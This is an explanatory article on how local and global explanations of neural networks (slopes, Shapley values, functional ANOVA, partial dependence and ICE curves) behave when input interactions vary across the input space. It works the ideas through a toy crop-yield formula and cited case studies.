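# Local and Global Explanations of Neural Networks When Interactions Depend on the Input

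## What do local and global explanations of a neural network describe?

A neural network is a computer model that turns a list of numbers, its inputs, into a prediction. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its predictions fit a set of known examples. The weights are usually too many and too entangled to read directly, so researchers have developed methods to describe how the prediction depends on the inputs. A local explanation describes this dependence at or near one list of inputs, and a global explanation describes it over a whole set of lists. Scientists now use both widely, usually when a network predicts well and they want to know what it learned. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) lists examples from neuroscience, physics, biochemistry, economics and the earth sciences.

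Suppose an agronomist has trained a network to predict the yield of a field plot from two inputs, water and nitrogen fertiliser. It predicts well on plots that were not in the training data. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the network computes exactly this function:

f(w, n) = w + n + 2wn

Here w is water and n is nitrogen, both in standard deviations from the average plot, so 0 is average and 1 is well above average. The output f is the predicted yield relative to a reference yield, so it can be negative. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) uses the same formula in a toy example that doesn't involve crops.

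The function f is the fitted model, the rule that maps inputs to output after training, regardless of the weights that implement it. It is distinct from the real process, which involves roots and soil. An explanation of f describes how the network's output depends on water and nitrogen. Oh and Jin argue that, without outside evidence, accurate prediction and a faithful explanation cannot establish that real plants respond in the same way.

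Each pair of values (w, n) is a point, and the set of all such points is the input space. "Location" always means a point in this space, so a plot's location depends on how much water and nitrogen it gets, not on where it is on the farm.

### Why a linear model needs only one number per input

If the agronomist had fitted a linear model instead, say yield = a + bw + cn, one more unit of water would change the predicted yield by b, whether the plot was dry or wet and whatever its nitrogen level. So b is both a local explanation of every prediction and a global explanation of the whole model. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) point out in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* that a linear model's effects are identical across the entire input space. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) say that an important reason people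 find linear models interpretable is that their coefficients explain them both locally and globally.

No single weight in a neural network describes how an input affects the prediction the way a coefficient in a linear model does. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) show the contrast in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, using data from Portuguese schools. Their linear model predicts a student's mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese, and the predicted grade rises by 0.77 points for each extra point in Portuguese. They then fit a three-layer network to all the available student attributes, and the mean squared error on held-out students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of that gain may come from the extra attributes rather than the network. In the network, a large value of one first-layer weight may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged,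 depending on all the other weights.

### Local effects

The local effect of water on a particular plot is how much the model's output changes when water changes from its value there and nitrogen stays fixed. The finite difference f(w + h, n) − f(w, n) measures this effect for a step of chosen size h. Dividing that difference by h and letting h shrink towards zero gives the slope (the partial derivative). For the yield function, the slope with respect to water is 1 + 2n. It is 1 at average nitrogen (n = 0), 3 on a heavily fertilised plot (n = 1), and −0.4 on a poor plot (n = −0.7), where more water lowers the predicted yield.

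The slope and the finite difference per unit of water are equal here because f is a straight line in w for any fixed n. They can differ where a function bends. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an output that rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part both slopes are zero, even though the inputs are the reason the output is so high. Scholbeck and colleagues would replace slopes entirely with finite differences, because the tangent line may be far from the function after a full-unit step. They acknowledge that finite differences also have limitations. Two endpoints don't show the function's shape between them, and a large step can land in a part of the input space where the network had no training data.

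The Jacobian at a point is the table of the output's slopes with respect to each input variable. With a single output, it has one row. On the plot with w = 1 and n = −0.7, the Jacobian is (−0.4, 3), and on the plot with w = 1 and n = 1, it is (3, 3).

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into pieces and is exactly linear, up to a constant, inside each piece (Amoukou and Brunel, *Regional Explanations*, 2026). The Jacobian is constant within a piece, so the network has coefficients there, but they change from one piece to the next. According to Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), the scientist then has to interpret a large collection of linear models instead of one nonlinear network, which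 turns a very hard mathematical problem into a merely challenging data problem.

### Main effects and interactions

The slope of water varies in the yield function because of the term 2wn. The terms w and n are the main effects of water and nitrogen, since each depends on one input alone. The term 2wn is an interaction effect because it cannot be written as a function of water plus a function of nitrogen. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives the general test, which is that an input takes part in no interaction if the model can be written as a function of that input plus a function of all the others.

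Main effects need not be straight lines. A term such as w² would make the slope of water change with water itself, without any interaction. An effect can therefore depend on location without depending on any other input.

### Attribution

A slope describes how the prediction would change if an input changed. Scientists often want to explain the prediction itself instead. For example, the model predicts −1.1 for the plot with w = 1 and n = −0.7, and a scientist may want to know how much of that comes from the water. An attribution is a number that credits one input variable with part of one prediction.

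Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show that the two requests differ even for a linear model. Take a forecast of capital in ten years equal to 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. For deciding where the next dollar should go, the slopes suffice, and the second investment wins easily. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. (They call slopes "local" and contributions "global", which has nothing to do with how much of the input space a statement covers.)

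Each contribution in that example is the slope times the input, which is the simplest attribution method. On the agronomist's plot, water's contribution is −0.4 × 1 = −0.4 and nitrogen's is 3 × −0.7 = −2.1. These add up to −2.5, but the prediction was −1.1. The difference is the interaction term, which equals −1.4 on this plot and is counted twice because it affects both slopes.

For some networks, the sum does equal the output. Arcadia Science works with ReLU networks that have no bias terms (the constants that a layer normally adds), and for these the Jacobian times the input reproduces the output to within rounding error. This doesn't show that a network has the right local effects. At w = 1 and n = 1, the yield formula gives 4, with slopes of 3 and 3. A bias-free ReLU network that also outputs 4 there must have slopes that add up to 4, so they can't both match the formula's.

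The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, handles the double counting in another way. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes the procedure: add the inputs one at a time in random order, credit each with the change it brings when it enters, and average over all the orders. With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula, which *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) writes out in full, is short:

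Shapley value of water = ½ [v(water) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(both) − v(nitrogen)]

Here v is the model's average prediction when the named inputs keep this plot's values and the rest vary over a set of comparison plots, called the background distribution. Suppose water and nitrogen are unrelated across those plots. Then v(nothing) = 0, v(water) = 1, v(nitrogen) = −0.7 and v(both) = −1.1. Adding water first changes v by 1, and adding it after nitrogen changes v by −0.4. Water's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.3. The same calculation gives −1.4 for nitrogen. The two values sum to −1.1 because Shapley values always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

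Water thus gets positive credit on a plot where the same model predicts that more water would reduce the yield. On this plot's poor soil, the water lowers the prediction by 0.4, but averaged over the soils of all the comparison plots it raises the prediction by 1, and the Shapley value is the midpoint of these two effects. A Shapley value is local in the sense that it belongs to a single prediction, but its calculation uses points all over the input space. Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a defect. They construct a model that switches between two linear formulas with different inputs, and show that inputs from the inactive formula still receive credit.

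The choice of comparison plots also matters. Hiabu and colleagues work through this same point assuming the two inputs have a correlation of 0.3. The Shapley value of the first input then drops to zero, because the main effect contributes 0.4 and the input's half of the interaction contributes −0.4.

| Plot with w = 1, n = −0.7 (prediction −1.1) | Water | Nitrogen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.4 | 3 | n/a |
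| Slope times input | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| Shapley value, inputs unrelated | 0.3 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Shapley value, correlation 0.3 | 0 | −1.7 | −1.7 |

(The last row sums to −1.7 because the average prediction is then 0.6 and no longer 0.)

Most of this disagreement would disappear in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five attribution methods they compare, including slope times input, are equivalent when the model is linear. In a linear model, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the input's value and its average. Ancona and colleagues argue that when inputs interact, one number per input is too little to describe what the model does, and each method captures a different part.

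### How far an explanation reaches

The difference between local and global explanations is a matter of degree. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both as simple models that approximate the network well on some region of the input space. The region is a ball of radius r around one input for a local explanation, and the whole part of the input space that matters for the task for a global one.

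For the yield function, a linear approximation can become less accurate as the ball grows. At the plot with w = 1 and n = −0.7, the Jacobian gives an approximation whose error is exactly twice the change in water times the change in nitrogen. The error is 0.02 when both inputs change by 0.1, but 2 when both change by 1, which is larger than the prediction the agronomist set out to explain.

Hiabu and colleagues draw an often-missed distinction between two kinds of global explanation. One gives a single number per input, such as the average slope of yield with respect to water, which is 1 when average nitrogen is 0. The other gives a set of functions, one for each main effect and each interaction. For the yield model these are w, n and 2wn, which together describe the model completely. On their account, early interpretability research concentrated on single numbers and then turned to local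 methods, largely because single numbers describe a model poorly when interactions are present. Interest has since returned to global explanations, and *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes recent work as increasingly aimed at explaining a model's behaviour across the entire input space.

The full set of functions is a realistic goal for a network with two inputs, but the number of possible terms doubles with each additional input, and most networks in use have more than two. In *Effector*, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) explain a network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 11 inputs, including the hour, the temperature and whether it is a working day. A complete decomposition could have 2,048 terms. That is too many to read, so a shorter summary is more practical, such as one average curve for each input. The average curve for the hour blends two patterns,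 because the network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days.

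## When does an effect depend on where in the input space it is measured?

Some kinds of variation in a local effect are much easier to summarise than others. In the yield function, the slope with respect to water is 1 + 2n. This differs at every nitrogen level, but one short rule covers all of them: each extra unit of nitrogen adds 2 to the slope. That 2 is the mixed derivative, ∂²f/∂w∂n, which is found by differentiating f with respect to one input and then differentiating the result with respect to the other.

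Four small functions show how far rules like this reach.

| Function | Slope with respect to x₁ | Mixed derivative in x₁ and x₂ | What suffices as a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | 0 | One number |
| x₁² | 2x₁ | 0 | One curve |
| x₁x₂ | x₂ | 1 | One number for the interaction |
| x₁x₂x₃ | x₂x₃ | x₃ | No single number for the pair |

The first function is linear, so its effect is the same everywhere. The slope of x₁² runs from −4 at x₁ = −2 to 4 at x₁ = 2, but it depends only on x₁, so a single curve plotted against x₁ is correct for every input. No such curve exists for x₁x₂, because its slope with respect to x₁ equals x₂. The strength of that interaction is the same everywhere, though, so one number can describe it.

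A product of three inputs is hard to summarize because the interaction between any two depends on the third. Suppose the agronomist's network also took temperature t, in standard deviations from the average, and its formula contained the term wnt. Through this term, extra nitrogen raises the slope of water on warm plots (t = 1), lowers it on cold plots (t = −1), and has no effect on it at average temperature (t = 0). The average strength of the interaction between water and nitrogen over all plots is zero, which is right only for plots at average temperature.

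Squaring before averaging prevents this cancellation. Herbinger and colleagues use a definition by Friedman and Popescu, under which two inputs interact if the average of the squared mixed derivative with respect to them is positive. For wnt, that average is 1. Squaring also discards the sign, so the agronomist learns that water and nitrogen interact, but not on which plots the combination helps.

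A single number can describe the three-way interaction in x₁x₂x₃, because the mixed derivative in all three inputs is 1 everywhere. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) defines the interaction effect among any number of inputs as this kind of derivative. The derivative is constant here because the function is a simple product. In a trained network the third derivative may vary, and an interaction effect can vary even with only two inputs. An example from the paper contains the term x₁ sin(x₂), whose mixed derivative is cos(x₂) and so varies between 1 and −1 as x₂ changes.

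### Functional ANOVA

Mixed derivatives describe a function point by point. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) describes it as a whole, by splitting it into a constant, a main effect for each input, an interaction for each pair, and so on up to a term that involves all d inputs:

f(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x₁, …, x_d)

According to *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026), Hoeffding introduced the functional ANOVA decomposition in 1948 for independent inputs, and Stone and later Hooker extended it to dependent ones.

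This equation alone doesn't determine the terms. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that one can move effects between the main terms and the interactions without changing a single prediction. The yield function is an example:

w + n + 2wn = 2(w + ½)(n + ½) − ½

The left side has two main effects and an interaction, while the right side has an interaction and a constant but no main effects. Both sides give the same yield for every plot, so two agronomists could draw contradictory explanations from the same model.

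The logical functions AND and OR have the same problem. They look like different ways for two yes/no inputs to combine. But once Lengerich and colleagues move as much of each function as possible into the main effects, those effects are identical, and the remainders are exclusive-or patterns of the same size with opposite signs.

If the inputs are independent, one further requirement settles the matter: every term must average to zero over each of its own inputs. The product (w + ½)(n + ½) fails, since its average over water is ½(n + ½). The terms that do satisfy the requirement have an explicit formula, which Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, state for any set S of inputs:

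f_S(x_S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} E[f(X) | X_T = x_T]

The term for a set of inputs S is the model's average over all inputs outside S, minus the terms for the smaller subsets of S. For the yield function, averaging over nitrogen leaves w and averaging over water leaves n. Subtracting both from f leaves 2wn, so the agronomist's formula was already in the required form. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Each main effect contributes 1 and the interaction contributes 4, which is two-thirds of the variance in predicted yield.

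Those averages depend on which plots go into them. Over richer plots, where nitrogen averages 1, the main effect of water becomes 3w and the interaction becomes 2w(n − 1), although the network hasn't changed and the mixed derivative is still 2. Whether x₁x₂x₃ has any pair terms also depends on the data. If the three inputs are independent and average zero, every main effect and pair term is zero, and the whole function is a three-way interaction. If x₃ averages 1 instead, a pair term x₁x₂ appears. By the derivative definition, x₁ and x₂ interact in both cases.

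Lengerich and colleagues found that these choices affect results on real data. In a model of Californian house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude implied that the most expensive real estate was in the Pacific Ocean. They attributed this to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and it disappeared after they moved the averages into the main effects. In a model that imitates COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the data distribution used for averaging. Both models were ensembles of decision trees, for which the calculation is exact. For a neural network, they would first have to approximate the output with a piecewise constant function.

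### When the inputs are dependent

On real farms, the wetter plots may also be better fertilised, and averaging and subtracting then no longer isolates interactions. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) demonstrates this on a function with no interaction, a weighted sum of two correlated inputs. If the function is x₁ + x₂ and the correlation is 0.3, then x₂ is 0.3 on average when x₁ is 1, so the main effect of x₁ comes out as 1.3x₁. Likewise, the main effect of x₂ comes out as 1.3x₂. Subtracting both from the original function leaves an "interaction" of −0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂.

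A weaker requirement, called hierarchical orthogonality, solves this problem. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs. For example, the interaction between water and nitrogen must be uncorrelated with any function of water alone or of nitrogen alone, but the two main effects may be correlated with each other. Under this rule, x₁ + x₂ keeps its two main effects and has no interaction.

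Under this rule, if water and nitrogen follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.3, the main effect of water in the yield function becomes w + 0.55(w² − 1), which bends upwards. Very wet plots tend to be rich in nitrogen and very dry ones poor, so the product wn tends to be positive at both ends of the range. Water alone therefore predicts part of the product, and the decomposition includes that part in water's main effect. Hiabu and colleagues used the same correlation in their Shapley calculation but averaged over nitrogen as if it were unrelated to water, which keeps the main effect a straight line. Both results describe the network correctly, so a scientist who reports a "main effect" of water has to say which convention it follows.

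Hierarchical orthogonality gives a unique decomposition only if the inputs aren't too closely tied. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, x₁ + x₂ can also be written as 2x₁ or 2x₂. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) gave early conditions for uniqueness. Ferrere and colleagues assume that the inputs fill a box and that their density has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero, so every combination of values inside the box can occur. In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) make the weaker assumptions that no group of inputs is an exact function of another group and that the statistical dependence between groups is not degenerate, so it is less than perfect. Even these conditions can fail in ordinary scientific data. For example, if the agronomist included the percentages of sand,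 silt and clay in the soil as inputs, any two would determine the third.

Earlier theorems established that the terms exist but gave no basis for constructing them. Ferrere and colleagues provide one, made of polynomials divided by the density of the inputs involved, so the terms can be found by estimating coefficients. In their experiments, main effects and pair interactions often captured most of the variance in the model's output. This supports using short summaries and suggests that the hard case may often account for little of the variance. It is weaker evidence about local effects, because a term can add little variance overall and still have a steep slope in a small part of the input space.

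### Why ReLU networks have no second derivatives to measure

A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear inside each one. Its second derivatives are therefore zero inside every piece and undefined on the borders between pieces. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that methods based on the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, detect no interactions in such networks. The interactions still exist as changes in slope from one piece to the next.

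The smallest example is f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Where the sum is negative, both slopes are 0, and where it is positive, both are 1. To measure the interaction without derivatives, one can evaluate the function at the four corners of a square and ask whether changing both inputs together does more than the two separate changes combined. With corners at −1 and +1:

f(1, 1) − f(1, −1) − f(−1, 1) + f(−1, −1) = 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2

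Around the point (2, 2), with steps of 0.5 in each direction, the square's corners have coordinates of 1.5 and 2.5. The whole square lies inside one linear piece, so the result is 5 − 4 − 4 + 3 = 0. With steps of 3 around the same point, the coordinates are −1 and 5. The square now crosses the border of that piece, and the result is 10 − 4 − 4 + 0 = 2. The measured interaction therefore depends on both the point and the step size.

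Smaller steps don't help either. Around the origin, steps of h give a difference of 2h on a square of area 4h², so the interaction per unit of area is 1/(2h). This ratio grows without limit as h shrinks, whereas for a smooth function it would converge to the mixed derivative. Any statement about the interaction must therefore specify a step size, and it makes sense to base that on the science, for instance on the difference between two fertiliser doses that a farmer might choose.

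Janizek and colleagues instead replace each ReLU after training with a smooth approximation, the SoftPlus function (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which approaches the ReLU as β grows. They cite a proof that the swap barely changes the network's outputs and first-order attributions. It does change the second derivatives, which were zero before. With SoftPlus in place of ReLU in the example, the mixed derivative on the old border is β/4, so it is 2.5 for β = 10 and 0.25 for β = 1. At (2, 2) it is about 0.02 for β = 1 and practically zero for β = 10. Interaction scores built on second derivatives therefore depend on the choice of β. A small value is more convenient, because Janizek and colleagues prove a bound for one-layer networks on the number of gradient evaluations their method needs, and this bound grows with β².

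The Hessian can also fail to detect interactions in a smooth network. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network that computes exclusive-or, with a large output when exactly one of two switches is on. The output is flat around all four possible inputs, so the Hessian is zero at every data point, even though the effect of each switch depends on the other. Lerman and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit for their own image method, since derivatives measure only local change.

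For regression, Lerman and colleagues use networks with a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU. For classification, they rely on the softmax, the final step that converts a network's raw scores into probabilities, to supply the derivatives. If the rest of the network consists of ReLUs, the raw scores are linear within each piece of the input space, so any mixed derivative there comes from the softmax alone. Within a piece, inputs can therefore interact in their effect on the probabilities but not on the raw scores.

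### The scale of the output

The mixed derivative of exp(x₁ + x₂) is the function itself, so its inputs interact at every point, and more strongly where the output is larger. Its logarithm is x₁ + x₂, which has no interactions. A biologist who trains one network on bacterial counts and another on the logarithms of the same counts could therefore find interactions throughout the first network and none in the second.

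Lengerich and colleagues tested this with a blend of two functions, (1 − λ) log(x₁x₂) + λx₁x₂. At λ = 0, their procedure found two logarithmic main effects and no interaction. At all other values of λ, the interaction had the same pattern and grew stronger as λ increased.

Statisticians have argued about the same problem for two decades, in models far simpler than neural networks. Logit and probit models pass a weighted sum of inputs, u, through an S-shaped curve F to obtain a probability. Researchers who suspect an interaction add a product term, so that u = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ plus other terms, and then look at β₁₂. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that this coefficient is not enough to determine the size of the interaction effect on the probability, or even its sign. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors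 in logit and probit models*, give the mixed derivative in full:

∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ = β₁₂F′(u) + (β₁ + β₁₂x₂)(β₂ + β₁₂x₁)F″(u)

The second part comes from the bend in the curve. It can outweigh the first and remains when β₁₂ is zero. Norton and colleagues report that a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly.

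They also computed the effect for each of 12,365 American adults, using a logit model of whether the person had visited a doctor's office in 2000. The interaction between age and years of education was negative on average. Among people with a predicted probability near 0.2, it was positive for half and negative for half, while near 0.8 it was negative for everyone. In a second model, a probit, the coefficient on the product of being male and being uninsured was not statistically significant, but the interaction effect on the probability ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 and was significant for many people.

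The main dispute is whether all of this should be called "interaction". Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, separates "conceptual" interactions, in which one variable changes how another works, from "mechanical" ones, which arise only because the curve flattens near 0 and 1. In his example, the probability of buying a house depends on liking it (x₁) and on its investment value (x₂), with u = x₁ + x₂ and no product term. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 15 percentage points when x₂ = −2 and 23 points when x₂ = −1. Once the probability is above 50%, the same increase in x₁ adds less as x₂ rises. Scientists who study protein mutations face a similar complication when a measured signal levels off, and they call the curve responsible a global nonlinearity.

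Averaging doesn't resolve the dispute. Simonsohn says Ai and Norton propose computing the interaction at every data point and reporting the mean, but agrees with Greene's objection to this in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models* (2010). When the product coefficient in the house example is 0.25, the interaction is +0.11 in one part of the range and −0.08 in another, so a reader learns little from the average of +0.015. Greene prefers to examine the effects without statistical tests, and the only such method Simonsohn mentions is plotting.

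Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019) use four probabilities in *Stata tip 134* to show how much the scale can matter. Switching z on raises the probability of an outcome from 0.05 to 0.10 when x = 0, and from 0.10 to 0.19 when x = 1.

| How to express the effect of z | When x = 0 | When x = 1 | Apparent interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.05 | 0.09 | Positive |
| Ratio of probabilities | 2.0 | 1.9 | Negative |
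| Ratio of odds | 2.1 | 2.1 | None |

Dow and colleagues recommend reporting both differences and ratios unless theory strongly favours one. Buis (2010) argued in *Stata tip 87* that the two can be used to answer different questions, and Dow and colleagues wrote partly because other researchers had cited him to justify reporting ratios alone. In Buis's data on American women, a college degree raised the odds of a high-status job from 0.32 to 0.79 for white women and from 0.14 to 0.49 for black women. The odds rose by a larger amount for white women and by a larger ratio for black women, though the difference in ratios was not statistically significant. Buis regards both descriptions as accurate.

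Simonsohn would choose the scale based on the research question. Suppose a school texts the parents of students who miss homework. If the researcher wants to know how many more students will get an A, the answer should reflect the ceiling on grades, so the probability is the right scale. If grades are only a proxy for how involved students become, the ceiling is a nuisance, and the coefficient is the better measure. The same reasoning applies to a neural network classifier, where the researcher can explain either the probability or the raw score it is computed from.

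Changing the scale cannot remove every interaction. If g is a smooth function with a positive slope everywhere, the slope of g(f) is the slope of f multiplied by the positive number g′(f), so rescaling can change the size of a local effect but not its sign. When all the inputs are positive, a logarithm turns both x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ into sums, so even the hard case becomes additive. When the inputs take both signs, the slope in x₁ changes sign with the other inputs, and no increasing rescaling can make the function additive. The same is true of the yield function, because more water raises the predicted yield at n = 1 and lowers it at n = −0.7 on any increasing scale.

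## What does an average of local effects keep, and what does it lose?

An average reduces thousands of local effects to one number or one curve. Several kinds of average are common, and they measure different things. The yield function f(w, n) = w + n + 2wn can illustrate all of them if water (w) and nitrogen (n) are unrelated across plots and each follows a bell curve.

The simplest average of local effects is the mean slope, which statisticians call the average marginal effect. For water in the yield function it is 1. This is how much the average prediction would rise, per unit of water, if every plot received slightly more. Scholbeck and colleagues distinguish the mean slope, such as the average effect of age on disease risk across all patients, from the slope at the average input, such as the effect for a patient of average age and body weight. For water the two are equal. If the slope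 for water were n², the mean slope would still be 1, but the slope on a plot with average nitrogen would be 0.

The mean absolute attribution is the average of an input's Shapley values over all predictions, ignoring their signs. For water it is 0.93. It measures how far the input typically moves a prediction from the average prediction, in either direction. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, point out that this number combines an effect's size with its frequency. An input scores 0.1 if it shifts one prediction in a hundred by 10 and leaves the rest unchanged, or if it shifts every prediction by 0.1. They found rare but large effects in a model of mortality risk, an ensemble of decision trees built from data on 14,407 people. Some medical test results ranked low in global importance but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few individuals.

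The partial dependence curve, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, keeps more detail. For water, it shows what the model would predict on average if every plot had a given amount of water. To draw it, the agronomist sets every plot to the same water level, leaves each plot's nitrogen unchanged, and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this at other water levels. For the yield function, the curve is a straight line of height w.

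If the agronomist skips the averaging, she gets one curve per plot. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these as individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The partial dependence curve is their average at each point. The ICE curve of a plot with nitrogen n is the line n + (1 + 2n)w, which rises steeply on plots rich in nitrogen and falls where n is below −0.5. It falls on 31% of plots, although the average curve rises throughout.

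A SHAP dependence plot also shows every input separately. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a widely used family of methods for computing Shapley values, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) proposed the plot as an alternative to partial dependence. Each prediction is a dot, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis, so the plot shows how much credit the input received at each value.

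Interactions appear in this plot as vertical scatter. In the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, for example, a systolic blood pressure of 180 adds different amounts of risk for different people, because high blood pressure raises the predicted risk more in the young than in the old. For the yield function, the dots have height w + wn. At w = 1, their standard deviation is 1, while that of the ICE slopes is 2, because the Shapley value assigns half of the interaction to nitrogen.

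### An effect that changes sign

Herbinger and colleagues use a simulation in which averaging removes an effect almost completely. They draw three inputs independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and generate the output as follows:

y = 3x₁ + x₃ + noise, if x₃ is positive
y = −3x₁ + x₃ + noise, otherwise

The output does not depend on x₂. They then train a network with a single hidden layer of 10 units on 500 examples. Its R², the share of the output's variance that the predictions account for, is 0.94 on 10,000 new examples. Noise limits any model to an R² of about 0.97, so the network has learned most of the predictable variation.

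Yet its partial dependence curve for x₁ is nearly flat. About half of the ICE curves rise and half fall, and they cancel. In the formula that the network approximates, the slope with respect to x₁ is 3 for half of the inputs and −3 for the other half, so the usual summary numbers are easy to work out:

mean slope = ½ × 3 + ½ × (−3) = 0
mean absolute slope = ½ × 3 + ½ × 3 = 3
standard deviation of the slope = √(½ × 3² + ½ × 3²) = 3

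| Summary of the slope in x₁ | Value | What a reader might believe from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | x₁ is as irrelevant as x₂ |
| Mean absolute value | 3 | x₁ matters a lot, perhaps with the same slope everywhere, as in y = 3x₁ |
| Standard deviation | 3 | The effect varies widely, perhaps with most slopes near zero |

Each of these beliefs is wrong or incomplete, but the three numbers together are much more informative than any one of them. The mean and standard deviation imply that the squared slope averages 9. The square of the mean absolute slope is also 9, which is possible only if every slope has the same size. Since the mean is 0, half of the slopes must be 3 and half −3. (If the slopes followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the mean absolute slope would be 2.4.) A reader with all three numbers could therefore deduce that there are two equal groups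 with opposite effects, but not that x₃ determines which group an input belongs to.

The partial dependence curves do worse than the mean absolute attributions. The curves for x₁ and x₂ are flat and the curve for x₃ is a line with slope 1, so they describe the model y = x₃. That model would account for about 10% of the variance in the output, while the interaction accounts for 88%. The mean absolute attributions at least identify the right inputs. For the exact formula, they are 0.75 for x₁, 0.86 for x₃ and 0 for x₂.

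The slopes with respect to x₃ can mislead in the opposite way. In the formula, the slope is 1 everywhere except at x₃ = 0, where the output jumps by 6x₁. A reader who saw a mean slope of 1 and no spread would conclude that x₃ interacts with nothing. Goldstein and colleagues fitted boosted decision trees to a very similar function and found that the slopes differed between inputs only within 0.025 of the jump. A finite difference that crosses zero would easily reveal the interaction.

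Interactions also make an average harder to estimate. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sampling variance of a partial dependence curve is the variance of the ICE curves divided by the number of examples. Apart from differences in overall level, the ICE curves vary only because of interactions. With 500 examples of the sign-changing formula, the slope of the average curve for x₁ typically misses zero by about 0.13, because x₃ will not be positive in exactly half of the sample. A reader could mistake this slope for a weak effect, when it is what remains after two strong, opposite effects nearly cancel.

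### Bike rentals and risk scores

Bicycle rentals are a milder case. Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly rentals from 10 inputs, using 2011 and 2012 data from the Capital Bikeshare system. Like the network that Gkolemis and colleagues explained, it predicts rush-hour peaks only on working days. The average curve for hour of day gives more weight to working days because there are more of them. Someone who used that curve to decide how many bikes to put out on a Sunday would prepare for rush-hour peaks that the model doesn't predict for that day.

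As one might guess, the difference between working and non-working days explains most of the variation. Treating the two separately removes 88% of the heterogeneity in the effects of the hour and the working-day variable, though the curves for working days still differ somewhat from one another.

In their second case, they trained a support vector machine, another flexible model, to predict whether a defendant's COMPAS score for risk of violent reoffending was high or low. The data covered 3,373 African-American and white defendants, and the inputs were age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. On average, the predicted risk falls with age and is slightly higher for African-American defendants than for white ones.

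Both averages combine groups that the model treats differently. For defendants with few prior crimes, the predicted risk falls quickly with age and is low by about 32, but for those with more than four prior crimes it falls slowly. The gap between ethnic groups is slight among older defendants with few prior crimes and younger ones with many, but larger among those over 32 with more prior crimes and those under 32 with fewer. An auditor who saw only the average gap could decide it was too small to pursue. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias from its data, but they draw no conclusion about COMPAS itself because their model only imitates its scores.

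### What ICE curves reveal about heterogeneity

ICE curves are the most direct check on an average. If an input doesn't interact with the others, changing the others moves its ICE curve up or down without changing its shape, so all the curves are parallel. Curves with different shapes mean there is an interaction. To make the shapes easier to compare, Goldstein and colleagues shift every curve to start at zero, or plot the curves' slopes instead of their heights.

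They applied this to a trial of treatments for depression, using the 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The standard linear analysis had found no significant difference between the two treatments, and the average curve from a more flexible model was also flat. But the individual curves crossed. Depending on the patient, the model predicted that taking the drug instead of therapy would change the score on a standard depression scale by −3 to +3 points, a range of clear clinical importance.

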